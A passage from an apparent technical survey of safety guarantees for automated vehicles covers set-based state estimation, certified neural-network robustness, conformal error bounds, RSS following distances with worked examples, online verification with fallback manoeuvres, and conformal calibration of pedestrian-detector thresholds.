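so it shrinks only if the errors come close to both limits. If they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 m, ten readings narrow the interval to 0.18 m on average. If they never exceed 0.1 m in practice, the interval stays at least 0.8 m wide however many readings the camera takes. The standard error of an average always falls with the square root of the number of readings, but that calculation assumes independent errors. If every reading is 0.2 m too high, the calculated standard error still falls towards zero and the average stays 0.2 m off. The interval stays 1 m wide and contains the truth.

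*Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (Cohen, Mann and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for estimating the fixed parameters of a control system. The estimator's error shrinks to zero when there are no disturbances, but when there are bounded disturbances, the error is guaranteed only to shrink to within a fixed distance of zero that depends on how informative the data are.

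### Zonotopes for several quantities at once

A vehicle has to estimate several quantities together, and a separate interval for each loses the connections between them. Suppose a car's position is 11 ± 1 m and its speed is 10 ± 1 m/s. One second later its position is 21 ± 2 m, and the highest positions are possible only if the speed was also high. A zonotope keeps this connection. It consists of all the points

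c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ, called generators, describe the independent sources of uncertainty. Here c is (21, 10), with generators (1, 0) for the starting position and (1, 1) for the speed. If the camera now shows that the car is at least 22.5 m along, the speed must be at least 10.5 m/s. Two separate intervals would not reveal this.

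Zonotopes are popular because a computer can rotate, stretch, shift and add them exactly. But the intersection of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, so the estimator has to enclose it in one. Ellipsoids are a common alternative that takes a fixed amount of memory, but even the sum of two ellipsoids needs an enclosure. Each enclosure preserves the guarantee but makes the set slightly larger.

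Reachability analysis repeats such steps to enclose every state a system could reach. The prediction from [10, 12] to [10.8, 13.2] is its simplest case.

### A camera's position from the corners of a sign

*Perception with Guarantees* applies reachability analysis to a camera image to find the camera's pose (three position coordinates and three angles) relative to an object of known shape, such as a stop sign or runway markings. It uses an event camera, which picks up edges well because its pixels respond to changes in brightness. Each pixel in the image is either on or off.

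If the pixel position of a sign's corner is uncertain, a set of poses is possible. A corner X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The real camera in the paper has f = 533. If a corner is 0.2 m to the side and appears between 100 and 101 pixels from the centre, the sign must be about 1.06 to 1.07 m away. If the sideways distance could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 m, the same pixel range would allow distances from 0.79 to 1.33 m. Other corners are then needed to narrow the range, which is possible because the sign's known shape fixes the distances between them.

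With six unknowns, the method does most of the computation in advance. It divides all the poses under consideration into hundreds or thousands of boxes. For each box, it calculates a region of the image certain to contain the object for every pose in the box. This calculation uses a variant of the zonotope that can also represent curved relationships.

When an image arrives, the method discards every box whose region does not cover the pixels that are on. For each remaining box, it finds the pixels that could contain each corner of the object. These pixels limit the possible poses, as in the one-corner example, and the method removes the rest of the box. The remaining pieces form the certified set.

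| Test | Share of the searched poses that remains | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft landing, three runway markings | 0.16% to 0.64% | 2.1 to 2.8 s |
| Real sign, raw images | 5.5% | 3.4 s |
| Real sign, after noise removal | 1.2% | 2.1 s |

The figures are averages over 100 simulated poses for each runway marking and 138 real images of slow-moving-vehicle signs, 0.5 to 1.5 m from the camera. The certified set contained the true pose every time.

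The percentages measure volume in six dimensions, which makes the sets seem smaller than they are. If a set with 1.2% of the volume had shrunk equally in every direction, it would still span almost half of each range, or about half a metre in distance. The real sets may have a different shape, but a small volume does not ensure a small width in metres, which is what a planner needs.

The run times of 2.1 and 3.4 seconds are also too long for traffic, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 30 m and 47 m in those times. The researchers ran the method in MATLAB on an ordinary processor and expect a faster language and a graphics processor to shorten the run time considerably.

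The proof assumes that the object is clearly visible, that its shape is known to within stated limits, and that no one has tampered with it. It also assumes that noise changes no more than a set number of pixels and never switches off pixels along the object's edges. For the real images, the researchers set this number at 1% of all pixels after looking at the noise they had recorded. Rain on the lens could change more pixels than that. As with intervals, if the method discards every box, an assumption must have failed, but a failed assumption can also produce a wrong set that looks normal. Because the method needs an object of known shape, it could help a car locate itself relative to a sign but not find a pedestrian.

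### Proving that small changes cannot alter a label

No such geometry is available for a neural network that labels images. Certification starts from a trained network and one image x, and asks whether the network gives the same label to every image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, is a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. Even if each value may change by at most two steps up or down, written ε = 2/255, an image has about 10²¹⁴⁷ possible versions. No one can test them all, so a verifier has to analyse the whole set at once.

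Interval bound propagation bounds a network's output by carrying intervals through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose pixel a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and pixel b in [0.1, 0.3]. One neuron computes a + b, which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and another passes on a. If the network's score is the first minus the second, interval arithmetic puts it between −0.1 and 0.5. The score equals b, which is always positive, but the intervals do not record that both neurons depend on a. The method is fast and never wrongly certifies an image, but it can fail to certify a network that is robust. More exact verifiers split the problem into many smaller cases, which can take a very long time.

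Developers therefore train networks so that a verifier can succeed. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the ideal objective as

minimize the average over training images of the largest loss that any allowed change can cause.

Robust training takes the largest loss over the allowed pixel changes to each image, then averages over images, so a rare kind of scene can count for as little as in ordinary training. The largest loss is too hard to compute exactly. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss from the worst change that a search finds, which may underestimate it, while certified training uses an upper bound, such as one from interval propagation.

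The two approaches produce very different networks. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, an adversarially trained network labelled 88.7% of unchanged images correctly, and 72.4% correctly under a strong set of attacks. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Melis and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the first on attacked images while keeping its interval bounds tight. The second network labelled 79.2% of unchanged images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images it labelled correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change could alter the label, was 65.1%.

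Obtaining the proof thus lowered ordinary accuracy by more than nine points, much as making a fixed-gain filter robust to noise lowers its accuracy. Part of this loss is avoidable. In a test on another dataset, the researchers gradually reduced the weight on the interval bounds. Ordinary and certified accuracy both rose at first, and certified accuracy collapsed only at lower weights.

### Has the gap narrowed?

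The best earlier certified accuracy at 2/255 came from the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Other work builds networks with a known Lipschitz constant K, so the output can change by at most K times the change in the input. If the top label's score leads by a margin m, and K bounds the change in that same margin, no input change smaller than m/K can change the top label. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters.

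| Method | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* | 2/255 in each value | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| Melis and colleagues | 2/255 in each value | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* | 8/255 in each value | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| Melis and colleagues | 8/255 in each value | 53.7% | 35.8% |
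| Best method of 2025 in the comparison by Hu and colleagues | 36/255 in total | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| Hu and colleagues | 36/255 in total | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The "total" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A total of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than one step, so these certificates cover a different kind of change, often a much smaller one. For changes of up to 8/255 in each value, an older network with a known Lipschitz constant still has the highest certified accuracy, at 40.4%.

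Certified accuracy has risen, but the gap between it and ordinary accuracy has not clearly narrowed. With a limit on the change to each input value, the new method gained at most half a point of certified accuracy and lost one to two points of ordinary accuracy. With a limit on the total change, certified accuracy rose by 3.4 points and ordinary accuracy by 5.5, so the gap widened from 8.9 to 11.0 points. The second result is still progress because both figures improved, and a small gap is not good in itself, since a network can have one when both accuracies are low.

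On ImageNet, a harder collection with a thousand categories, Hu and colleagues reached 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, compared with 52.3% and 40.7% for the best earlier network. A car that acted only on certified labels would have no usable label for most of these images.

A certified label can also be wrong. If a network mistakes a cyclist for a traffic sign, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake under every small change to the input. On the road, no correct label is available to reveal the error.

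### Error bounds that depend on where the vehicle is

An alternative is to treat the network as a black box, measure its errors, and apply worst-case reasoning only to the rest of the system. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (December 2025) does this for vehicles whose motion follows a known model. It derives a limit on the network's error from recorded runs, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction, because a true worst-case limit is hard to justify.

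The method divides the possible states into regions, because a single limit for the whole drive would have to cover the places where perception is worst. For each region i, it takes the runs that passed through, records each run's largest error there, and chooses a limit ηᵢ that a new run will exceed in that region with probability at most αᵢ. The probabilities αᵢ add up to 5%, so a run stays within the limits everywhere with probability at least 95%. A search algorithm places the boundaries between regions to keep the limits tight where they matter most. The reachability analysis then assumes the worst error within each limit, so its sets contain the vehicle throughout the run with probability at least 95%.

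The first test compared this with limits that vary over time rather than by region. It used a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to gather momentum to climb a hill, using blurred camera images. With seven regions, the summed size of the reachable sets fell by 21%, from 5.508 to 4.360, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the total was about 9.5 or more, far larger than with the older method.

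In the second test, a one-tenth-scale racing car used lidar to take a corner. The total area fell by only half a per cent, from 2.469 to 2.456 m². The guaranteed distance from the walls grew by about a centimetre, to 21 cm, and the error limits held in 97.5% of test runs, up from 94.6%. The method's benefit therefore depends strongly on the system, and it was larger for the simpler one.

The 95% guarantee is also far too weak for a road vehicle, because it allows one run in twenty to break its limits. A stronger guarantee requires more data, because with n recorded runs the method cannot support a failure probability below 1/(n + 1) in one region. The 1,500 runs used to set the limits for the hill-climbing car could support a failure probability of about 1 in 1,500 for a single region, or about 1 in 200 for seven regions together.

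### Fog, glare and unfamiliar objects

The main objection to certified perception is that the certified changes are not the ones that cause crashes. In a simple model of fog, the camera receives a share t of the light from the scene, and the fog supplies the rest. If t = 0.8 and the fog is white, a dark car with a brightness of 0.2 appears at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. This thin fog changes the pixel by 41 steps out of 255, about five times the benchmark's larger limit and twenty times its smaller one. Glare can turn part of an image completely white.

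Certificates for small changes are useful because such changes include sensor noise and deliberate tampering that no person would notice. But a certificate for changes of 2/255 is not evidence that a detector works in fog.

A better reply is to define the admissible set by physical quantities, as *Perception with Guarantees* does for the camera's pose. Turning a camera by a few degrees can change thousands of pixels completely, but six numbers describe every possible pose. One could treat fog the same way and certify every value of t between 0.5 and 1. The set would contain much larger changes than the benchmark allows, but only those that fog can produce. The guarantee would then depend on how well the fog model matches real fog, which is uneven and scatters light from headlights.

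Engineers can also measure perception errors in bad weather and design the car to allow for them. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* tests this on the camera-based cruise control whose errors grow in rain and fog. A second network learns from simulated drives which true states could have produced each perception output. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states, such as the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. If these states always include the true one, and the controller would be safe with perfect perception, the vehicle provably stays safe.

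The simulations combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. Without the correction, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with rain and fog. With it, the car completed 33 of them safely, and trips took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state had been outside the learned set at some point. On new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The result is impressive for so little lost time, but it is an improvement in average performance, because the proof fails whenever the set does not contain the true state.

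An unfamiliar object is harder to deal with, because engineers can neither model it nor record it in advance. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, point out that verifiers bound the output of a trained network, not its distance from the truth. They propose error bounds that grow as an input gets further from the training data. The basic reasoning is simple. Suppose the true quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the network's output by at most K. If the network's error at the nearest training example is e, its error at distance d from that example is at most

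e + (L + K)·d.

An unusual input then gets a wide bound, so the planner can slow down. In a simulated control task with several vehicles, Ataei and colleagues reduced the average collision rate to 1.1%, from 1.8% with their earlier method.

The bound is only as reliable as the assumed value of L, which engineers cannot derive from the network. They might be able to estimate L for a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the distance to the car ahead. No finite L exists for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is present, because the answer changes abruptly even when the image changes gradually.

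## Predicting other road users: safe distances under worst-case assumptions

To brake in time, an automated car has to allow for what other road users might do over the next few seconds. Most prediction software forecasts each road user's most likely path, or a few likely ones. A worst-case predictor instead computes every path a road user could take within stated limits, and the planner keeps the car clear of all of them.

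*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) compares two approaches to prediction on a two-lane road with an oncoming car and pedestrians on the pavement. A planner that considers only the most likely paths predicts that everyone will continue at constant speed, so it may be unable to avoid a pedestrian who steps into the road. If it instead considers every physically possible path, it cannot even pass the oncoming car, because that car could swerve across the centre line. A usable method therefore has to exclude some physically possible movements from its predictions.

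### Deriving a safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that a computer can check. A car surrounded by traffic cannot rule out every crash, so RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes one. The car must not hit the one ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

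The rule about the car ahead leads to a formula for the following distance, with these symbols:

- v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the leading car.
- ρ is the follower's response time.
- a is the follower's highest possible acceleration during the response time.
- b_min is the braking that the follower is sure to achieve.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the follower expects of the leader.

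In the worst case, the leader brakes at b_max just as the follower is accelerating. During the response time the follower covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v + aρ. It then brakes at b_min and needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The leader stops after u²/(2b_max). If the leader brakes harder than the follower, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The initial gap must therefore be at least

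d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − u²/(2b_max)).

If the gap falls below d, the follower has the response time ρ to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is large enough again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one ahead, provided the leader never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that such collisions do not occur, using a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof.

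Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s and the follower could be accelerating at 3 m/s². If the follower is sure to brake at 4 m/s² and the leader may brake at up to 8 m/s², the distance is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m.

With 6 m/s² for both cars, it is

10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 33.3 ≈ 16 m.

The table adds other combinations. The last column gives the traffic one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly this distance.

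| Follower brakes at least (m/s²) | Leader brakes at most (m/s²) | Required distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 16 m | 3,500 |
| 6 | 8 | 24 m | 2,500 |
| 6 | 10 | 29 m | 2,100 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 4 | 10 | 48 m | 1,400 |
| 4 | no limit | 68 m | 1,000 |

A road can carry more than twice as many cars at a following distance of 16 m as at 43 m, but the assumptions behind the shorter distance exclude a leader that brakes at 8 m/s². If the leader does brake that hard, a follower 16 m behind that brakes at 6 m/s² can hit it at a closing speed of about 9 m/s (34 km/h). The proof is equally valid for both distances, so a car's safety and usefulness both depend on the admissible set. With no limit on the leader's braking, the follower has to treat every car ahead as if it were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would make normal traffic impossible.

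Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the formula can fail when the follower has better brakes than the leader, and they add a term for this case. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader, perhaps a loaded lorry, at no more than 4 m/s², the formula gives a distance of zero. But the follower keeps gaining on the lorry until it has slowed to the lorry's speed, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 m to avoid a collision.

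### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values in the formula, because these values determine what a driver may assume about others. The engineering association IEEE took a step in this direction in April 2022 with its standard IEEE 2846-2022. An IEEE overview (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

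The standard describes common situations, such as following a car, driving alongside one, meeting a pedestrian near a crossing and approaching an intersection with a blocked view. For each, it lists the quantities for which a safety model must assume limits. When a car follows another, the model must assume a maximum braking rate for the car in front. When a car has traffic both in front and behind, the model must also assume a maximum response time and a minimum braking rate for the driver behind.

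The standard gives these limits as symbols, not numbers, so developers choose the values unless a regulator does. As of January 2022, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. Germany lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency. A later guide, IEEE (2024), describes ways to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes and validate the choice.

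Worst-case assumptions about pedestrian speed can vary widely. IEEE's literature review gives an average of 1.8 m/s and a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers at intersections, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running, which is about the top speed of a world-class sprinter.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 m to the side of a car's path, and the car responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². If the pedestrian's assumed top speed is 1.8 m/s, the car can drive at up to 50 km/h and still either stop in time or get its front past before the pedestrian reaches its path. If the assumed top speed is 4.6 m/s, the car can drive at only about 7 km/h, and at 12.4 m/s no speed is safe. People run into roads at a measurable rate, so the definition alone is not enough to choose among these assumptions.

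### All legal movements and a fallback manoeuvre

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) base the admissible set on traffic law in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. Their software computes every position each road user could physically occupy at each moment, using the reachability analysis that *Perception with Guarantees* applies to camera images. It then removes the positions that road users could reach only by breaking the law.

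The set of positions that another vehicle could reach grows quickly with time. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) assumes that other vehicles accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s² and exceed the speed limit by up to 20%. If the limit is 50 km/h, a car now moving at 10 m/s could be anywhere within a 5 m stretch of road after one second and a 19 m stretch after two.

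The legal rules then shrink the sets. Vehicles may not reverse, leave the road or change into a lane for oncoming traffic. Pedestrians may use crossings, and those already walking towards the road may cross it more or less straight. Those walking alongside the road may step onto its edge. Leaving out a traffic rule makes the sets larger and the car more cautious, so it does not weaken the guarantee.

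Few plans stay clear of such sets for several seconds, so the software approves only a short part of a plan at a time:

1. The car's ordinary planner proposes a path, which may rely on the most likely behaviour of others.
2. The software checks that the first part of this path stays outside every set.
3. It computes a fallback manoeuvre that leads from the end of this part to a standstill in a safe place, also outside every set.
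4. If both steps succeed, the car drives the first part. Otherwise it continues on the last approved path and, if necessary, carries out the fallback manoeuvre at the end of it.

The car thus always has an approved way to stop, whatever the ordinary planner outputs. RSS can serve as a similar safety layer. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses a design in which the car switches to a simple fallback controller when the RSS condition no longer holds, and switches back once it holds with a margin.

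### How often the safety layer stepped in

Pek and colleagues recorded urban traffic with a BMW and applied their method to the recordings. In one scene, the simulated car had to turn left across a cycle lane and oncoming traffic, so it waited for a cyclist to pass and then turned ahead of an oncoming car. In the other scene, a man looking at his phone walked into the road, and the simulated car slowed down to let him cross.

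The car avoided a collision in both scenes with each of three planners, even one that ignored all other road users. With that planner, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² before the intersection but stood there for less than two seconds. However, the researchers had relaxed the legal rules for the man with the phone because he seemed inattentive, so the test does not show that the software could have identified him as a risk by itself.

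Pek and Althoff tested the method in a moving car, and the fallback manoeuvres prevented every collision in 127 experiments with foam dummies and simulated road users. They also recorded a human driving a 17 km route near Munich four times in afternoon traffic, and later checked the driver's inputs as if an automated planner had proposed them. On the drive with the most interventions, the software would have started a fallback manoeuvre in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.64%. The researchers examined each case and considered about half justified.

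| Reason for the intervention | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Uncertain information about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Software did not know who had right of way | 33 | No |
| Software failed to find an existing fallback manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the mapped area | 7 | No |

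The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff expect that passengers would not have noticed it immediately, though a driver close behind might have.

More complete maps and better software should prevent most of the unjustified interventions. But the low rate also depends on the assumed limits, which are mild in Pek and Althoff's list of settings. They limit other vehicles' braking to 5 m/s², half the German figure, and pedestrians' speed to 2 m/s, less than half that of the fastest jaywalker at an intersection in IEEE's review. Wider limits would have triggered more interventions.

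### Stop-and-go driving and the traffic behind

The Science Media Centre, a British press office, collected scientists' comments on the paper by Pek and colleagues in its *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London thought the method was so conservative that it led to low speeds and stop-and-go driving. John McDermid of the University of York noted that in one test the car was on a fallback path more than half the time, which could make it a nuisance to others and possibly unsafe. This is consistent with the rate of 1.64%, because McDermid was describing a few seconds at a difficult intersection, while most of the Munich drive was easy.

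A car that brakes hard to keep its own safety guarantee can also endanger the people behind it. Suppose an automated car and a human driver behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, and the driver needs one second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s². The driver needs a gap of 20 m if the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², and 37 m if it brakes at 6 m/s².

RSS makes the driver behind responsible for this gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this rule because a car that also had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind might have to brake and accelerate at the same time. With this rule, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and apply the strictest one.

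The controller in *Robust Safety for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic with Delays and Disturbances* (2023) does account for traffic behind the automated car. In a simulated line of six vehicles, it was designed to keep safe gaps for that car and the four human drivers behind it. It reduced the danger when one of those drivers suddenly accelerated. This seems better than relying on blame, at least where the automated car has room to brake more gently.

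Relying on legal behaviour raises a similar problem. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex said in the same collection of comments that it would be "cold comfort" to a victim's family that the automated car had not caused the crash. Pek and colleagues reply that their software detects violations and adds them to its prediction. That helps with a speeding car some distance away, but if a pedestrian illegally steps out just ahead, the updated prediction may leave no safe path.

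### Limits that change with the road

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, consider worst-case design suitable when engineers know the limits of a disturbance well, the limits do not change unexpectedly, and the resulting behaviour is not too cautious to use. The limits on a road's grip can easily change unexpectedly, and a single limit that covers every road makes the vehicle too cautious to use.

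If cars could brake at only 2 m/s² on snow, one set of limits for all weather would have to allow for a follower on snow and a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt. With the other values unchanged, the RSS distance at 20 m/s would be 101 m, even in summer. If both vehicles are known to be on snow, 26 m is enough.

Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own limits and its own proof. Each proof is exact, but it applies only if the car has identified the current conditions correctly. On the same snow, for example, the required distance rises from 26 to 59 m if the leader's tyres allow it to brake at 3 m/s². The grip can also change while the cars are braking.

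*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic version of this idea in a driving simulator. Every two seconds, a neural network that interprets images and text used the front camera view to label the road as dry, wet or snowy, along with the weather, time of day and artificial lighting. The system converted these labels into values for tyre grip and visibility, and used both to set RSS-based limits on braking, steering and following distance.

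When the vehicle ahead braked hard to a stop on a snowy road, the car with adaptive limits completed all 18 runs safely. With limits fixed for a dry road in good visibility, it completed only 9. On snow without a vehicle ahead, the car with adaptive limits again completed 18 runs, while the car with fixed limits completed 6 because it left its lane in curves.

Yang and colleagues describe the loss of speed as modest. On snow without a vehicle ahead, the car averaged 44.0 km/h with adaptive limits and 48.7 km/h with fixed ones. But these averages include only successful runs, and the car with fixed limits succeeded only at the lowest target speed on each route. A fairer comparison is with the adaptive car's average of 58.8 km/h on the same routes when dry. Snow slowed it by about a quarter. On dry roads, the adaptive limits did not slow the car. The average following gap doubled from 24 m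 in clear daylight to 48 m on unlit roads at night.

This result is useful, but the guarantee now depends on the labels being correct. After training on simulator images, the network got at least one of the four labels wrong in 1.7% of test images from the same simulator. It also had no label for ice.

Developers can also learn limits from recorded driving. *Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* (2025) uses such recordings to calibrate the highest risk a car may accept, and finds that a stricter limit makes driving less efficient. Like any bound based on past measurements, these limits fit ordinary traffic better than extreme movements.

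### What caution does to traffic flow

Larger gaps reduce the number of cars that fit on a road, but they also absorb disturbances. *CARL* (2024) measured both effects by simulating human-driven and automated cars on a ring road. It compared automated cars trained for safety with automated cars that used an earlier controller. While traffic was settling into a steady flow, the average speed was 29% lower with the safety-trained cars (3.48 m/s) than with the earlier controller (4.88 m/s).

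The simulation then disturbed the human-driven cars, and the difference almost disappeared, with averages of 3.31 and 3.35 m/s. Speeds also varied only about half as much with the safety-trained cars. Cars trained for efficiency averaged 3.95 m/s, faster than both. *EnduRL* (2023) also found that the gap in front of a cautious automated car damps disturbances.

Neither study tests a worst-case guarantee, because the cars learned how cautiously to drive from simulated traffic. The results still suggest that measurements in smooth traffic overestimate the disadvantage of large gaps. These results apply to dense, slow traffic and offer little evidence about a car that stops at an intersection because it cannot rule out an unlikely movement by another road user.

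### The guarantee depends on what the car detects

All these methods start from measured positions and speeds. If both cars brake at 6 m/s² and the follower overestimates the leader's speed by 2 m/s, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of 9 m instead of 16 m. IEEE's working group on behavioural safety puts perception and prediction errors outside the scope of IEEE 2846 and says the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

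Set-based prediction can handle some of these errors. It starts from a range of positions and speeds wide enough to cover a stated measurement error. If the type of a road user is uncertain, the software can compute the possible movements for every type, so the prediction can still include a crossing even if the label keeps changing, as it did in Tempe. Koschi also places imaginary road users wherever the sensors' view is blocked, so that the car approaches a hidden side street as if someone might come out of it.

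McDermid's objection is harder to answer. The safety layer will probably use the same sensors as the planner, because a separate set would cost more, and both can fail together. If the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, the software would not place an imaginary one there, because that part of the road appears empty.

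## Object detection: a miss-rate guarantee in each weather and lighting condition

A planner cannot keep clear of a pedestrian the detector missed, however cautious the planner's assumptions about pedestrians are. Engineers can make a detector miss fewer objects by lowering the confidence score required to report one. Conformal risk control, a statistical method, sets this threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays within a chosen limit. In its basic form, the method guarantees this only on average over all driving. Engineers can also apply it separately to fog, rain or night, but keeping the same limit then produces about two false alarms per image in some conditions and more than a hundred in others.

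### The confidence threshold

A detector proposes many boxes in each image and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software keeps only the boxes whose scores reach a threshold. A lower threshold keeps more real objects but also more false alarms. Researchers usually count an object as detected if the overlap between a kept box and the object's labelled box is at least half the area of their union.

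*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured the miss rates of eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The table shows the miss rates of four of these detectors.

| Threshold | Cascade R-CNN | CSP | ALFNet | MGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 15.1% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 25.1% | 34.1% | 41.9% |
| 0.50 | 8.1% | 35.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
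| 0.75 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 60.6% | 47.0% |

Raising ALFNet's confidence threshold from 0 to 0.25 nearly quintuples its miss rate. The same confidence score means different things in different detectors, so no single threshold suits them all. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that most research on detection in bad weather reports average precision, a metric that combines results at many thresholds. Average precision does not show how many objects a car would miss at the one threshold it uses.

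### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction uses an estimator's past errors to bound its next one. This method produced the error limits for the hill-climbing car and the racing car. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a common version. Suppose engineers want an interval that contains the true distance to the car ahead 90% of the time.

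1. They train the estimator on one set of images.
2. They run it on a separate calibration set, say 19 images with known distances, and record the size of each error.
3. They take the 18th smallest of the 19 errors, say 1.4 m.
4. For every new image, they report the estimate plus or minus 1.4 m.

This works if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 20 images is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks by size. It exceeds 1.4 m only if it is one of the two largest errors, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

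The argument does not depend on the quality of the estimator. A poor estimator has larger calibration errors and therefore wider intervals, but they still contain the truth 90% of the time. Taylor and colleagues found an example when they reran the code of an earlier conformal detector, which probably misplaced the boxes when it processed several images at once. In a small test, the method could still cover the objects, but it had to stretch the boxes by a factor of 4.7, compared with 1.24 when it processed one image at a time. The extra stretching made the boxes much less useful.

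### From intervals to a miss budget

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from intervals to other kinds of loss. The loss must have an upper limit and must never increase when the output becomes more cautious. For a detector, the loss Lᵢ(τ) can be the share of real objects in image i that it misses at threshold τ. With R̂(τ) for the average loss over n calibration images, the method chooses the highest τ for which

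[n/(n + 1)] · R̂(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the miss budget. The term 1/(n + 1) treats the next image as if the detector will miss everything in it. With 99 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the losses may add up to at most 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 19, so the calibration average must be no more than 19.2%.

To see why this is enough, suppose the engineers knew the next image's loss at every threshold. They could choose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 images is at most α. Because the images are interchangeable, the next image's expected loss at that threshold is also at most α. In practice the engineers don't know the next image's loss, so they assume it is as large as possible, which gives a threshold no higher than the one above. Lowering the threshold never causes more misses, so the expected loss is still at most α.

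The guarantee applies to the loss averaged over both the next image and the random choice of calibration images. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a related task, naming all the kinds of object in a photograph, with a 10% limit on the expected miss rate and 4,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, so the miss rate after a single calibration can easily be slightly above 10%.

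The guarantee also depends on how a miss is defined. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use conformal risk control to set a detector's threshold. Two of their losses depend only on whether the detector keeps as many boxes as there are objects, wherever the boxes are. A detector could draw a box around a tree, miss the pedestrian beside it, and still have zero loss under either one. Taylor and colleagues instead require a matching box for each object.

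Both groups average the miss rate over images rather than objects. If a detector misses the only pedestrian in one image and finds all ten cars in each of four others, its average miss rate per image is 20%, although it missed only one of 41 objects. Averaging over images gives more weight to a lone pedestrian on an empty road, which seems right for safety.

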